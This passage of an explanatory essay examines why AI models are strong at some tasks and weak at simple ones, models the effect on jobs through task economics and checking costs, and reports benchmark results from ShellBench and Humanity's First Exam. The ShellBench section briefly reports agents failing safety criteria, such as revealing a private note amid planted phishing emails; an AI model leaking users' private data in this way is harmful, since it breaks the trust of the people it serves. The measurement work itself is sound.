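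The evidence is also limited because progress is hard to measure on work that a program cannot mark. Metz reports that reinforcement learning works less well for creative writing and philosophy, where good and bad are hard to define. That is plausible, but philosophy has no equivalent of Cybench to confirm it. Narayanan suggests, also without a test, that AI cannot master legal argument as it mastered chess, because nothing can give it immediate and accurate feedback on millions of arguments.

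Errands fall somewhere in between. A developer can build a mock shop, reset it after every attempt and have a program check the basket, whereas practising in a real shop would mean paying for every wrong purchase. WebArena tests agents on realistic copies of websites, which are close to a mock shop. VentureBeat reports that success rates on it rose from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026. If agents are bad at errands because they lack practice, they should keep improving as developers build more mock websites, which would count against the claim that their failures will persist.

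### Letters, digits and clock hands

Software splits text into tokens and replaces each with a number before a language model receives it, so "strawberry" may arrive as two or three numbers that don't show its spelling. The model can learn the spelling only from training text that spells the word out. Working with tokens makes the model good at handling meaning across long documents but bad at questions about the characters in a word.

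Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse showed in *Tokenization counts* (2024) that the way a language model's tokenizer splits numbers affects the model's arithmetic. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 became 123, 456 and 7. Adding commas, as in 1,234,567, made the groups start from the right, so the units, thousands and millions of two numbers lined up. Both models added much more accurately with the commas, although the sums were the same. Leaving the commas out would not make the sums harder for a person in the same way.

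Some odd mistakes with characters have causes other than tokens. One example may be the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Jagged Intelligence*, another unsigned set of notes, mentions an analysis of a model's internal activity which suggested that the model was treating the numbers like Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. The mistake would then come from the training text. The notes give few details, so this explanation remains tentative.

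Images go through a similar conversion. A model's software divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describe its features. This preserves what is in a picture better than exactly where it is. The ClockBench test has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, scored 50.1%, while people scored about 90%, according to VentureBeat.

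Researchers then trained models on another 5,000 synthetic pictures of clocks. The models improved on the familiar designs but not on distorted dials or thinner hands. The fault may lie in how the model converts the image or in how it combines the positions of the two hands. Stanford's researchers favour the second explanation, because models that confused the hands also became worse at judging direction.

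Office workers can generally avoid the letter-counting problem, because a model can write a line of code to do the counting. Misjudging position is a bigger problem for agents that work from screenshots, because an agent that locates a button slightly too far to the left will click on whatever is there instead.

### What a colleague would know

When a manager tells a colleague to send the figures to Sarah, the colleague knows which Sarah the manager means, which figures are final and that Sarah is on leave until Monday. For this context, an agent has only what its harness provides and what it can look up. Training on public text cannot supply it, because it exists only in that office and often only in people's heads. An agent may therefore draft an excellent message and send it to the wrong person.

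In a post about automation reproduced by MarketNews, Karpathy says models lag on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. The evidence that missing context is a separate cause of failure is mostly anecdotal. Weeraman's question about the repair shop is a poor example of missing context, since the chatbots had every fact they needed.

A better test would be to give one agent the same tasks with and without a written briefing. If the briefing raised its success rate to a colleague's, missing context caused the failures. The test would also show how much of the failure is due to the agent itself. A temporary worker on her first day also doesn't know which Sarah the manager means, but she will usually ask.

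### How Google DeepMind would measure jaggedness

Calling a model "jagged" does not say how uneven it is. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this in January 2026, in Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues' *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They compare a model with people on each of a set of tasks and express the difference in standard deviations of the human scores:

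z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one superhuman result does not swamp the rest. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that list:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task has an index of zero. People are uneven too, but the comparison with a human average takes account of that.

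Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests: the 2025 AIME, which has 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The last row of the table applies their formulas to a hypothetical model that gets everything right.

| Model | AIME score and z | ARC-AGI-1 score and z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
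| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (2.29) | 75% (0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15 (2.50) | 100% (1.57) | 2.04 | 0.47 |

Gemini 3 Pro does better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests. It is also less jagged, because it improved more on the puzzles, which were a clear weakness of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average.

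The last row shows a weakness in the method. Even a perfect model would have an index of 0.47, because the human scores are spread differently on the two tests and both tests have a maximum score. Gemini 3 Pro's maths score was already close to the maximum, so its index was likely to fall anyway. The two human groups also differ, since the AIME average comes from students who qualified for the competition. Comparing the models with ordinary adults would make their maths look even more exceptional.

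Two tests are only enough to show how the arithmetic works, and the researchers left measuring real models to later work. The choice of tasks will matter most, and they suggest cognitive abilities (such as memory), practical skills, or the tasks people actually use AI for. A profile based on practical skills, such as the work activities in O*NET, would be the most useful for judging forecasts about office work. The researchers also offer an untested hypothesis that very jagged systems may mostly complement workers, who would do what the AI cannot, while smoother ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people and then replace them quickly.

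### What the view implies about professional work

How hard a task is for people does not reliably predict how hard it is for an AI model. Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal standard in maths but misread half of the clocks it was shown.

Even if human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, that is no evidence that a model can do professional work, because the causes of its uneven abilities can make its successes misleading as well as its failures. A model may excel at maths only because a program could check its answers during training. No program can measure whether advice suited a particular client, so success at maths is a poor guide to how well the model would advise one.

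It also matters which simple ability is missing. Hardly any job requires counting the r's in "barrier", and an accountant could manage without being able to read an analog clock. But misjudging the position of a button matters in any job that depends on websites built for people, and missing context matters in almost all jobs. If these last two weaknesses persist, they still count against the forecasts, because the jobs depend on those abilities.

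In his December 2025 essay *The Shape of AI*, Mollick gives the example of a systematic review, which gathers and compares the existing studies on a question. An AI can do nearly all of this work, but if it cannot email the original researchers to ask for unpublished data, a trivial task for a person, it cannot complete the review alone.

If the gaps in an agent's abilities were always in known places, an employer could have a person do only those steps. The consultants' experiment suggests that the gaps are hard to spot. A manager who delegates to a junior colleague can rely on her own sense of what is difficult and check the hard parts more carefully. With a jagged system, she may check the wrong parts. She must either test the agent on each kind of task beforehand or check everything it does, and both reduce the savings.

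The view gives the forecasters more support on whether the failures will last. If failures at simple tasks come from specific gaps in training or in the harness, developers can fix many of them without inventing a new kind of machine. Mollick notes that fixing one weakness can suddenly make a whole category of work possible. For example, AI had to build slides with code until Google's Nano Banana Pro became good enough at generating images to produce high-quality slides as pictures.

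Some gaps close quickly, as Gemini's jump from 41% to 75% on visual puzzles shows. But a program can mark those puzzles, so the theory of automatic marking predicts fast progress on them. The same theory suggests that the executives' forecasts are not equally plausible. Zuckerberg's was about software engineers, whose code a program can test. Suleyman's covered lawyers, project managers and marketing people, who produce much less that a program can mark, as well as accountants, whose books a program can at least check for balance.

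## The view that AI can take over tasks without replacing jobs

When software starts entering an accountant's invoices, she may get a pay rise, take on more clients or lose her job. For more than two decades, economists have tried to predict which will happen by treating a job as a bundle of tasks and asking which ones a machine takes over.

### How losing a task affects pay

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced this approach in 2003 to explain how computers had changed work. They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as adding up a column of figures. Computers also make people more productive at tasks for which nobody can write down the rules, such as persuading a client. Language models blur this distinction because they learn from examples and don't need explicit rules. Later versions of the approach don't rely on the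 distinction.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known later version. In their model, a firm assigns each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose that work. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so customers may buy more of it, and the firm then needs more of the tasks that people still do. Workers gain overall only if this second effect is larger. They fare worst when a machine is barely cheaper than they are, because it replaces just as much of their work but hardly lowers the price.

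Some technology doesn't take tasks away from workers. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) distinguishes automation from new tasks and from tools that make workers more productive. Checking an agent's output would be a new task. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) notes that improving a machine at a task it already does also tends to help workers, because it takes no further tasks from them.

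Many estimates of AI's effect on work start from exposure, a measure of how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* cites the best-known figures, from 2023, which estimate that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and half or more of the tasks of about 19%. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a task counted as exposed in those estimates if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. So an exposed task may still need a person for half the time it used to take.

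Measures of exposure also don't show which tasks a worker loses. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations that seemed doomed 40 years ago. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled statements and compiled reports. Inventory clerks examined stock, kept records and computed prices. Accounting clerks have since become fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks have become more numerous and worse paid.

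Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to expertise. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as copying figures, and left the ones that require training. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required some expertise, such as working out prices, so almost anybody could do what was left. The explanation fits both outcomes, but two occupations are too few to prove it, and the growth of online shopping may also have created work for inventory clerks.

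Agents' failures at simple tasks may therefore preserve workers' jobs without protecting their pay. If an agent can handle the tax law but often attaches the wrong file, the accountant keeps the task of attaching files. Many more people can do that than can do tax law, so her pay may well fall. Suleyman instead expects people to be left with the parts of their work that need judgment. In that case her pay could rise, as the accounting clerks' did.

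### When one weak task spoils the whole

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. The model, which *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends, multiplies workers' individual outputs together to get a firm's output, so one very bad worker can waste the efforts of all the others.

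Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to the tasks within production. If each task has a quality q between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect), the quality of the whole is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If an agent does nine tasks with a quality of 0.95 and a tenth with a quality of only 0.1, its average quality is 0.87 but Q is 0.06. The agent would therefore be nearly useless for the job despite its high average.

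Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others. Suppose a consultant writes reports and presents them to clients, and the quality of each task equals the share of her day that she spends on it. She does best by spending half the day on each, which gives a Q of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her employer then buys a machine that writes reports with a quality of 0.4. Its reports are worse than hers were, but she can now spend the whole day on presentations and do them perfectly, so Q rises to 0.4, a gain that comparing her with the machine one task at a time would miss.

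If the machine's reports improve to 0.9, Q also rises to 0.9. As long as the machine cannot present at all, the employer has nothing to sell without her, so she is worth 0.9 to the firm, up from 0.25. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's pay, but only if other people cannot easily do the presentations in her place.

If the machine also learns to present with a quality of 0.9, it produces 0.81 without her, and she adds only 0.09. She is still the better presenter, but the employer will now ask whether that 0.09 covers her wage.

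Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate how many workers AI will displace when the quality of a job's output is the product of the quality of each task. This holds if the machine cannot do the remaining task. If the machine can do it, a worker who does it better may still lose her job. The O-ring argument therefore depends as much as the critics' argument does on AI's failures persisting. It also fits some jobs better than others. In tax preparation, for example, a typing error in the covering letter does not ruin the return.

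Jones (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He expects growth to accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

Ide and Talamàs study what happens to pay as developers fix AI's weaknesses. They model problems with two sides, such as a tax case that requires both knowledge of the law and an understanding of the client. AI is better than people at one side and worse at the other. When AI improves at the side where it is already strong, workers always earn more, because the only problems it no longer passes to them are ones they could not have solved anyway.

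The effect of improving the AI's weak side depends on how people and AI work together. If the accountant can supply her understanding of the client while the AI supplies the law, fixing the AI's weakness removes the problems she was useful for, and her income falls. If she can help only by solving the whole case herself, many of the problems the improved AI stops bringing her are ones she couldn't have solved, so her income may rise if the AI is far enough ahead of her on the law. Ide and Talamàs don't measure which situation is more common. Agents that hand over one awkward step to a person seem closer to the first, so fixing each simple failure would reduce what people can earn.

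### Handing work back and forth

The O-ring model ignores the order of tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step, or an AI can do it and a person checks the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person then checks only the last step's output.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. An AI could do the three middle steps in one chain. The data scientist would then check the finished report without looking at the data or the analysis separately.

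Say that requesting and checking a piece of work takes t minutes of her time, and that the AI gets each step of a chain right with probability q. If she orders a new attempt whenever the result is wrong, the chain takes an expected

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

minutes of human time.

Under the formula, it can be worthwhile to give the AI a step that a person does faster. Suppose a task has three consecutive steps, and the AI succeeds at the first and third 95% of the time but at the second only 80% of the time. Each request and check takes the worker 10 minutes, and she can do the second step by hand in 10 minutes. Using the AI for that step alone would take her 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 minutes on average, so doing it by hand seems better.

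| Arrangement | Expected human time |
|---|---|
| AI does steps 1 and 3 separately, and a person does step 2 by hand | 31.1 minutes |
| AI does all three steps as one chain | 13.9 minutes |

If she does the second step herself, she has to check the first step and then hand the work back to the AI, and those interruptions outweigh the AI's extra failures. In this example, the firm should give the AI the second step if the AI succeeds at it more than about 36% of the time.

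That weakens the idea that people will keep the tasks agents do badly. A step that AI does with mediocre results may not keep anybody employed if it falls in the middle of a chain of tasks. The chain breaks only at a step where the AI almost always fails, such as sending the email, which Mollick's AI reviewer could not do.

The position of the steps that only a person can do matters as well as their number. Suppose a job has ten steps, and two of them need a person. If those are the first and last, the AI can do the other eight as one chain with one check. If they are the fourth and seventh, the AI's work splits into three chains with three checks. Demirer and colleagues call this scattering "fragmentation", and two jobs with the same exposure to AI can differ greatly in how fragmented they are.

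In the model, checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI did the whole analysis or only the writing. That seems optimistic, because a reader can spot a clumsy paragraph at once but may have to open the data to find out that the AI used last year's figures.

Demirer and colleagues also tested the model's predictions. They combined the tasks in O*NET with ratings of AI exposure and with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to generate one, and they also used business processes that practitioners had documented in order. In both sets, the steps that AI performed were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. AI was more likely to perform similar steps in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer of those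 steps when they were more scattered. These are correlations, but comparing similar steps in different workflows makes it less likely that the steps' own characteristics explain the pattern.

Employees also hand work over to each other, and the time this takes influences how firms divide tasks into jobs. An employee who does more kinds of task needs more skills, so she costs more per hour. If two employees split the tasks, the first must spend time handing work over to the second. AI can reduce both the skills a broad job requires and the time handovers take, so Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

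They predict uneven progress. Small improvements in AI may change nothing until it can reliably complete a longer chain of steps, at which point the firm reorganises several steps at once. If they are right, a year with little change in the job market is weak evidence that the next will be similar.

### Benchmarks and the work a firm actually has

Firms often choose an AI system by its score on a public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that the score can mislead them because the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from each firm's own. A system with uneven abilities may perform worst on the tasks that a particular firm does most often.

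Take a system that fails on 5% of contract drafts and 40% of web forms. A benchmark made up of equal numbers of each reports a failure rate of 22.5%. A law firm whose work is 80% drafts will see failures on 12% of its tasks, and an office whose work is 80% forms will see them on 33%. With two tasks, the difference between the firm's failure rate and the benchmark's is

(w − b) × (f₂ − f₁),

where w is the share of the firm's work made up of the second task, b is that task's share of the benchmark, and f₁ and f₂ are the failure rates on the two tasks. For the office it is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.40 − 0.05), or 10.5 percentage points.

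Gans says that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the system is worst at the tasks the firm uses most. Under the formula, "uses most" has to mean "uses more than the benchmark does". If the system is worst at forms, a firm whose work is only 30% forms will still have higher losses than a benchmark that is 10% forms. The difference would be zero if the firm's mix of tasks matched the benchmark's, or if the system failed equally often at every kind of task. Gans recommends that developers publish results for each kind of task, so that a firm can weight them by its own work.

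*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, another 2026 paper by Gans, has such a similar title that readers may take the two for versions of one work. The papers share a central term and some subject codes, and one may have grown out of the other, but neither abstract mentions the other paper and the arguments differ. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* is about users who cannot tell where a system's weak spots are.

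Its main example is a bridge whose pylons stand for what the model knows. The spans between them are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, and longer spans are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can accept an average of at most 6 metres, she should not cross, even though the engineer's average is below her limit.

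The same formula describes both cases. The engineer gives the long spans 50% of the weight and the walker gives them 80%, so the missing 1.8 metres is (0.8 − 0.5) × (8 − 2). But some users in the firm example do better than the benchmark suggests, while everybody who crosses the whole bridge does worse.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge becomes safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the long spans. Gans gives this as a reason benchmark scores can rise while users keep running into surprising failures. However, his general model places the pylons at random, whereas developers often hear about the worst gaps and fill those first, so a real system may become more even as it improves.

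Users who knew which tasks an AI system does reliably would use it only for those. They learn this from experience, which Gans expects them to gain slowly when the tasks are varied. Until then, they need to check the system's work.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes, and she needs 10 minutes to check an agent's version of it. If the agent got it wrong, she does the whole task herself. With a success rate of p, she spends an expected

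10 + (1 − p) × 30

minutes on each task. At a success rate of 62.5% that comes to 21.25 minutes. The agent saves her 8.75 minutes, or 29% of her time, but somebody still has to check every result and redo three tasks in eight. The employer saves labour without being able to do without the person.

The agent saves her time as long as it succeeds on more than a third of the tasks. But even an agent that never fails saves only two-thirds of her time unless she stops checking its work.

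She could also tell the agent to try again instead of redoing the work herself. By the formula for a single-step chain, she would spend an average of 10 / 0.625 = 16 minutes. This works only if the agent fails erratically, because an agent that always fails the same three tasks in eight would fail them again on every retry.

All these figures assume that her checks catch every error. If they catch only four in five, her expected time falls to 19 minutes because she redoes fewer tasks. She looks more productive, but 7.5% of the work she passes on is wrong. The agent saves her 11 minutes per task. If she makes no mistakes when working alone, that saving disappears once a missed error takes more than about two and a half hours to correct. Correcting a wrong figure might take less time than that in an internal memo, but it could take far more in a tax return.

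Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to become the main limit on what AI can contribute. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. They point out that AI first became popular for work people could check in seconds, such as chat, pictures and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer tasks, a firm may profit from using the results unchecked if others bear most of the cost of the mistakes. Checking with a second AI is cheaper than using people, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show how often firms already skip the checks.

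### Why a remaining human task may not protect jobs

People who hold this view can be right that every job will keep some human tasks, and many workers could still lose their jobs. If ten people do a job, agents take over 80% of their hours and demand for the work doubles, the firm needs

10 × (1 − 0.8) × 2 = 4

people. The occupation survives and six of the ten workers are gone.

Keeping all ten would require demand to grow fivefold. In May, Amodei said that people would expand the last 10% of their work to fill their time. If AI automates 90% of the hours, demand would have to grow tenfold for that to happen. Some services may have that much unmet demand, but a company that files one set of accounts a year will not want ten just because they have become cheap.

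Six jobs are lost only if the automated work no longer takes any human time. The table below adds the time spent checking to the same example. It assumes that every automated task used to take 30 minutes and that a person redoes the failed tasks by hand.

| How the firm uses the agents | Human time per automated task | Workers needed, same demand | Workers needed, double demand |
|---|---|---|---|
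| No checking | 0 minutes | 2 | 4 |
| Checking, 100% success | 10 minutes | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Checking, 90% success | 13 minutes | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| Checking, 62.5% success | 21.25 minutes | 7.7 | 15.3 |

When agents fail often enough to need constant checking, the firm saves only 23% of its labour and cannot cut its prices by much. Demand is therefore least likely to double in this case, although a doubling could save all ten jobs and create new ones. The last row is more realistic with demand unchanged, and more than two of the ten jobs then disappear. The largest losses come when employers stop checking, because they trust the agents or tolerate the errors.

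Workers may also spend longer on the tasks that remain. In Gans's essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents has more time to understand her client's aims and test a strategy, so the service improves. If the lawyers in the first example spent twice as long on the human part of each case, the firm would need eight of them instead of four. But clients would have to be willing to pay for the extra attention, and many people with a simple will or lease just want it done cheaply.

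Some economists think that a list of tasks leaves out much of what employers pay for. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that firms buy bundles of tasks, and that organisations also have to allocate authority and settle conflicts. In a 2025 passage that Willison quotes, Arvind Narayanan wrote that radiologists had embraced AI and their numbers were still growing, although he knew of no single task that they did better than AI. He suspected that people think others' jobs divide neatly into tasks because they don't know those jobs well.

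Narayanan's example shows that an occupation can grow even when AI matches people on every task tested, but not that it will keep growing. Requiring a person to have authority over the work is a particularly weak protection for the number of jobs, because one manager can answer for the work of many agents, just as one partner in a law firm already signs off the work of many associates. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model in *Genius on Demand* (2025), AI may completely displace routine workers in the long run if it becomes nearly as efficient as the most able people. Two of these three economists also wrote *O-Ring Automation*, so they evidently don't think a remaining bottleneck guarantees jobs permanently.

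Employers who cut ten jobs to four would probably keep the people best able to check the agents' work, usually the experienced ones. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true for junior staff even if no occupation disappears. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms would then have nobody to promote, because people learn to check work by first doing it. A firm that pays to train juniors anyway can lose them to a competitor once they are good at the work.

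## How often agents fail everyday tasks, and at which step

All three views assume that agents fail at simple tasks. Most of the examples people cite are single incidents, such as ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes on a drop-down menu, which don't show how often agents fail. Two tests released in November 2026 measured failure rates. In one, agents ran personal errands on a computer full of someone's files. In the other, models answered elementary questions many times.

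### A hundred errands

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench* from more than 10 million requests that people had made to AI assistants. They grouped similar requests and had a language model write a typical scenario for each of the largest groups. Developers then used these scenarios to build 100 tasks, each set on an invented user's computer. The requests in these tasks are short, with a median of 43 words, but the agent has to find what it needs among a median of 188 files, including emails, calendar exports, receipts and chat logs. Some of these are out of date, and a few are phishing emails.

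Twelve models tried every task in five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Each model made three attempts per task at each level in each harness. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, so the total was 53,100 attempts.

GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the twelve models, marked 90 of the tasks against lists of criteria, usually seven or eight per task. Tests written in code marked the other ten. Some of the criteria concern whether the work is right, and others concern safety, such as whether the agent revealed a private note. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so an agent that meets eight out of nine fails, as does one that does nothing.

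| Model | Single attempts that passed (pass@1) | Tasks passed three times out of three (pass^3) | Attempts that failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
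| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, failed more than a third of its attempts. It passed at least one attempt in three on 75.1% of the tasks, and all three on 48.8%. If it had a 62.5% chance of passing each attempt, whatever the task, the formulas for pass@k and pass^k would give about 95% and 24%. The real figures are much closer together, so Astra must pass some tasks consistently and fail others consistently. About two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it failed all three times, compared with about 14% if it had an equal chance on every task.

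An employer could find out which tasks Astra handles well and give it only those. But telling Astra to retry a failed task helps much less than its average suggests. By the same figures, a second attempt would pass only about 23% of the time. If a worker needs 10 minutes to check a task and 30 to do it herself, an attempt saves her time only when its chance of success is above one in three, so she would do better to take over after Astra's first failure. The price of an attempt hardly matters, since Koc and colleagues estimate it at $1.10 with Astra and $0.19 with Sol, far less than 10 minutes of an office worker's time costs.

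The pass rates don't mean that agents fail three in eight of the requests people actually make, because screening may have removed the easiest errands. Before its final review by people, each task had to pass an automated review that used attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and considered the task's difficulty as well as its fairness.

The rates also don't show that people would do better, because Koc and colleagues report no human scores. Someone working on her own computer would have a big advantage, since she would remember which price list was current. A temporary assistant who had never seen the files might miss one of the eight criteria quite often, and would certainly take longer than the agents, whose median run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness.

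### Choosing a restaurant and naming the files

One of the tasks shows how an agent can do the difficult part of an errand and fail at the end. A woman called Zainab asks for a short note that picks one restaurant for that evening and rules out the near-misses, along with "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". Four people are coming to dinner. One is allergic to shellfish and another to sesame, they want to spend about as much as usual, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45.

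Her computer holds 180 files, several of which would mislead a careless reader. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open until ten, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private party. Baan Thai has an open table, but at its more distant branch. Cicoria looks affordable, but the service charge makes it too expensive. The right answer is Kesar Kitchen, which has already confirmed a table for four and noted both allergies.

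Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 met every criterion except one, which required agents to name five files: the group chat, Zainab's travel calendar, her receipts from earlier dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, left out two of them in one attempt. The remaining 48 attempts failed on something else.

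Zainab did ask for the files, so the criterion isn't arbitrary. But "decisive" leaves room for judgment, and a sensible person might have named only the booking and the receipts. Hardly anyone would mind this in a note about dinner, but it would bother an auditor a lot if they had to trace every figure in a set of accounts.

The models were evidently able to name their sources. GPT-6.1 Sol failed on this criterion alone in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness, but in only one of nine in OpenClaw, another harness. Nine attempts is a small sample, and the two harnesses differ in several ways, so the cause could be the standing instructions, the tools or something else. Still, the same model did what Zainab asked when the software around it changed, so this kind of failure may not last long.

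### How much depends on the marking

Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues marked the attempts again without these criteria, the pass rate of Astra, the best model, rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Leaving out the criteria about outdated information as well raised it to 74.7%, so Astra still failed about a quarter of its attempts. This second change is generous, because an agent that relies on last year's price list has made a real mistake. Weaker models gained more from the lenient marking, and GPT-6 Luna's pass rate doubled to 38.4%.

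The AI judge also makes mistakes. People who marked a sample of the same decisions without seeing its verdicts agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they agreed with 10 of its 17 fails. An attempt has to meet every criterion, so a single mistake in either direction can change its result. Nobody marked whole attempts by hand, so it is unclear whether the published rates are too low or too high.

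The judge is also inconsistent. It marked 40 unchanged submissions several times, and six of them received both a pass and a fail. This may explain some of the tasks that Astra seemed to pass on one attempt and fail on the next. If so, Astra's failures are even more concentrated on particular tasks than they appear in the figures.

Several of the researchers, including the first author, maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses compared, so they had a stake in the results. OpenClaw came first by 0.01 percentage points, but fell to fourth under the lenient marking. The choice of harness explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained 96%.

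Those percentages partly reflect the wide range of models tested, from the best available to very cheap ones. Among the five best models, the harness explained 16.5% of the variation. Astra passed 65% of its attempts in a harness called Pi and 55% in Claude Code. That gap is far larger than the one between Astra and its nearest rivals.

In 711 attempts the agent met none of the criteria, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that it left no files. Four of the 59 combinations of model and harness account for about 70% of these attempts. Muse Wonder Full, a model made by Meta, failed this way in 19% of its attempts in Claude Code and in none of its attempts in Pi. That looks like an incompatibility between the model and the harness, which a firm would discover in its first week and could solve by switching harness.

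Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level improved the three leading models' scores by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a weaker model, gained 19 points and reached 49%, while Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4. The leading models may already find most of what they need at the lowest level. Extra reasoning also won't help much if a model has misunderstood what the user wants, because the model will be working on the wrong task.

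### Elementary questions, asked many times

An errand requires many abilities, so when an agent fails, it can be hard to tell which one was lacking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests one ability at a time. The exam, from Google, has 544 short questions, some text-only and some about a picture. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had no tools, so the results reflect the model and not its harness.

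The researchers began by collecting mistakes that people had shared on social media. Chatbots made this kind of mistake when they advised Anuradha Weeraman to walk to the repair shop without his car. A question like his is good evidence about the models that got it wrong, but it quickly becomes less useful for testing new ones. Once it is famous, people discuss the right answer online, where it can end up in the next model's training text. So the researchers wrote new questions and have published only about a fifth of them.

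A new question had to be easy to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models from the spring of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because the researchers started only from questions that a model had already failed, the results probably overstate how often models fail at simple questions in general.

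The researchers wrote three variations of each of these questions, changing details such as the wording or the objects but keeping the logic. The original question and its three variations make up a family. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on the measure that required all 16 answers to be correct. All five scored 100% on a matching measure that counted a success in any of four attempts, so they could answer every question but did not do so consistently.

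*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for individual models. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version than the one in ShellBench, came first, scoring 97.8% on a single attempt and completing 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7%, and the weakest model completed 18.6%. Mistakes also cluster here, since if Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each of 16 answers right, it would complete only 70% of families, rather than 92.4%.

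Faisal also reports that people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Four people answered the original questions, and the researchers kept a question only if at least three of them got it right. Surprisingly, the best model made fewer mistakes than the people did, even though the researchers had built the exam from questions that models fail and people pass.

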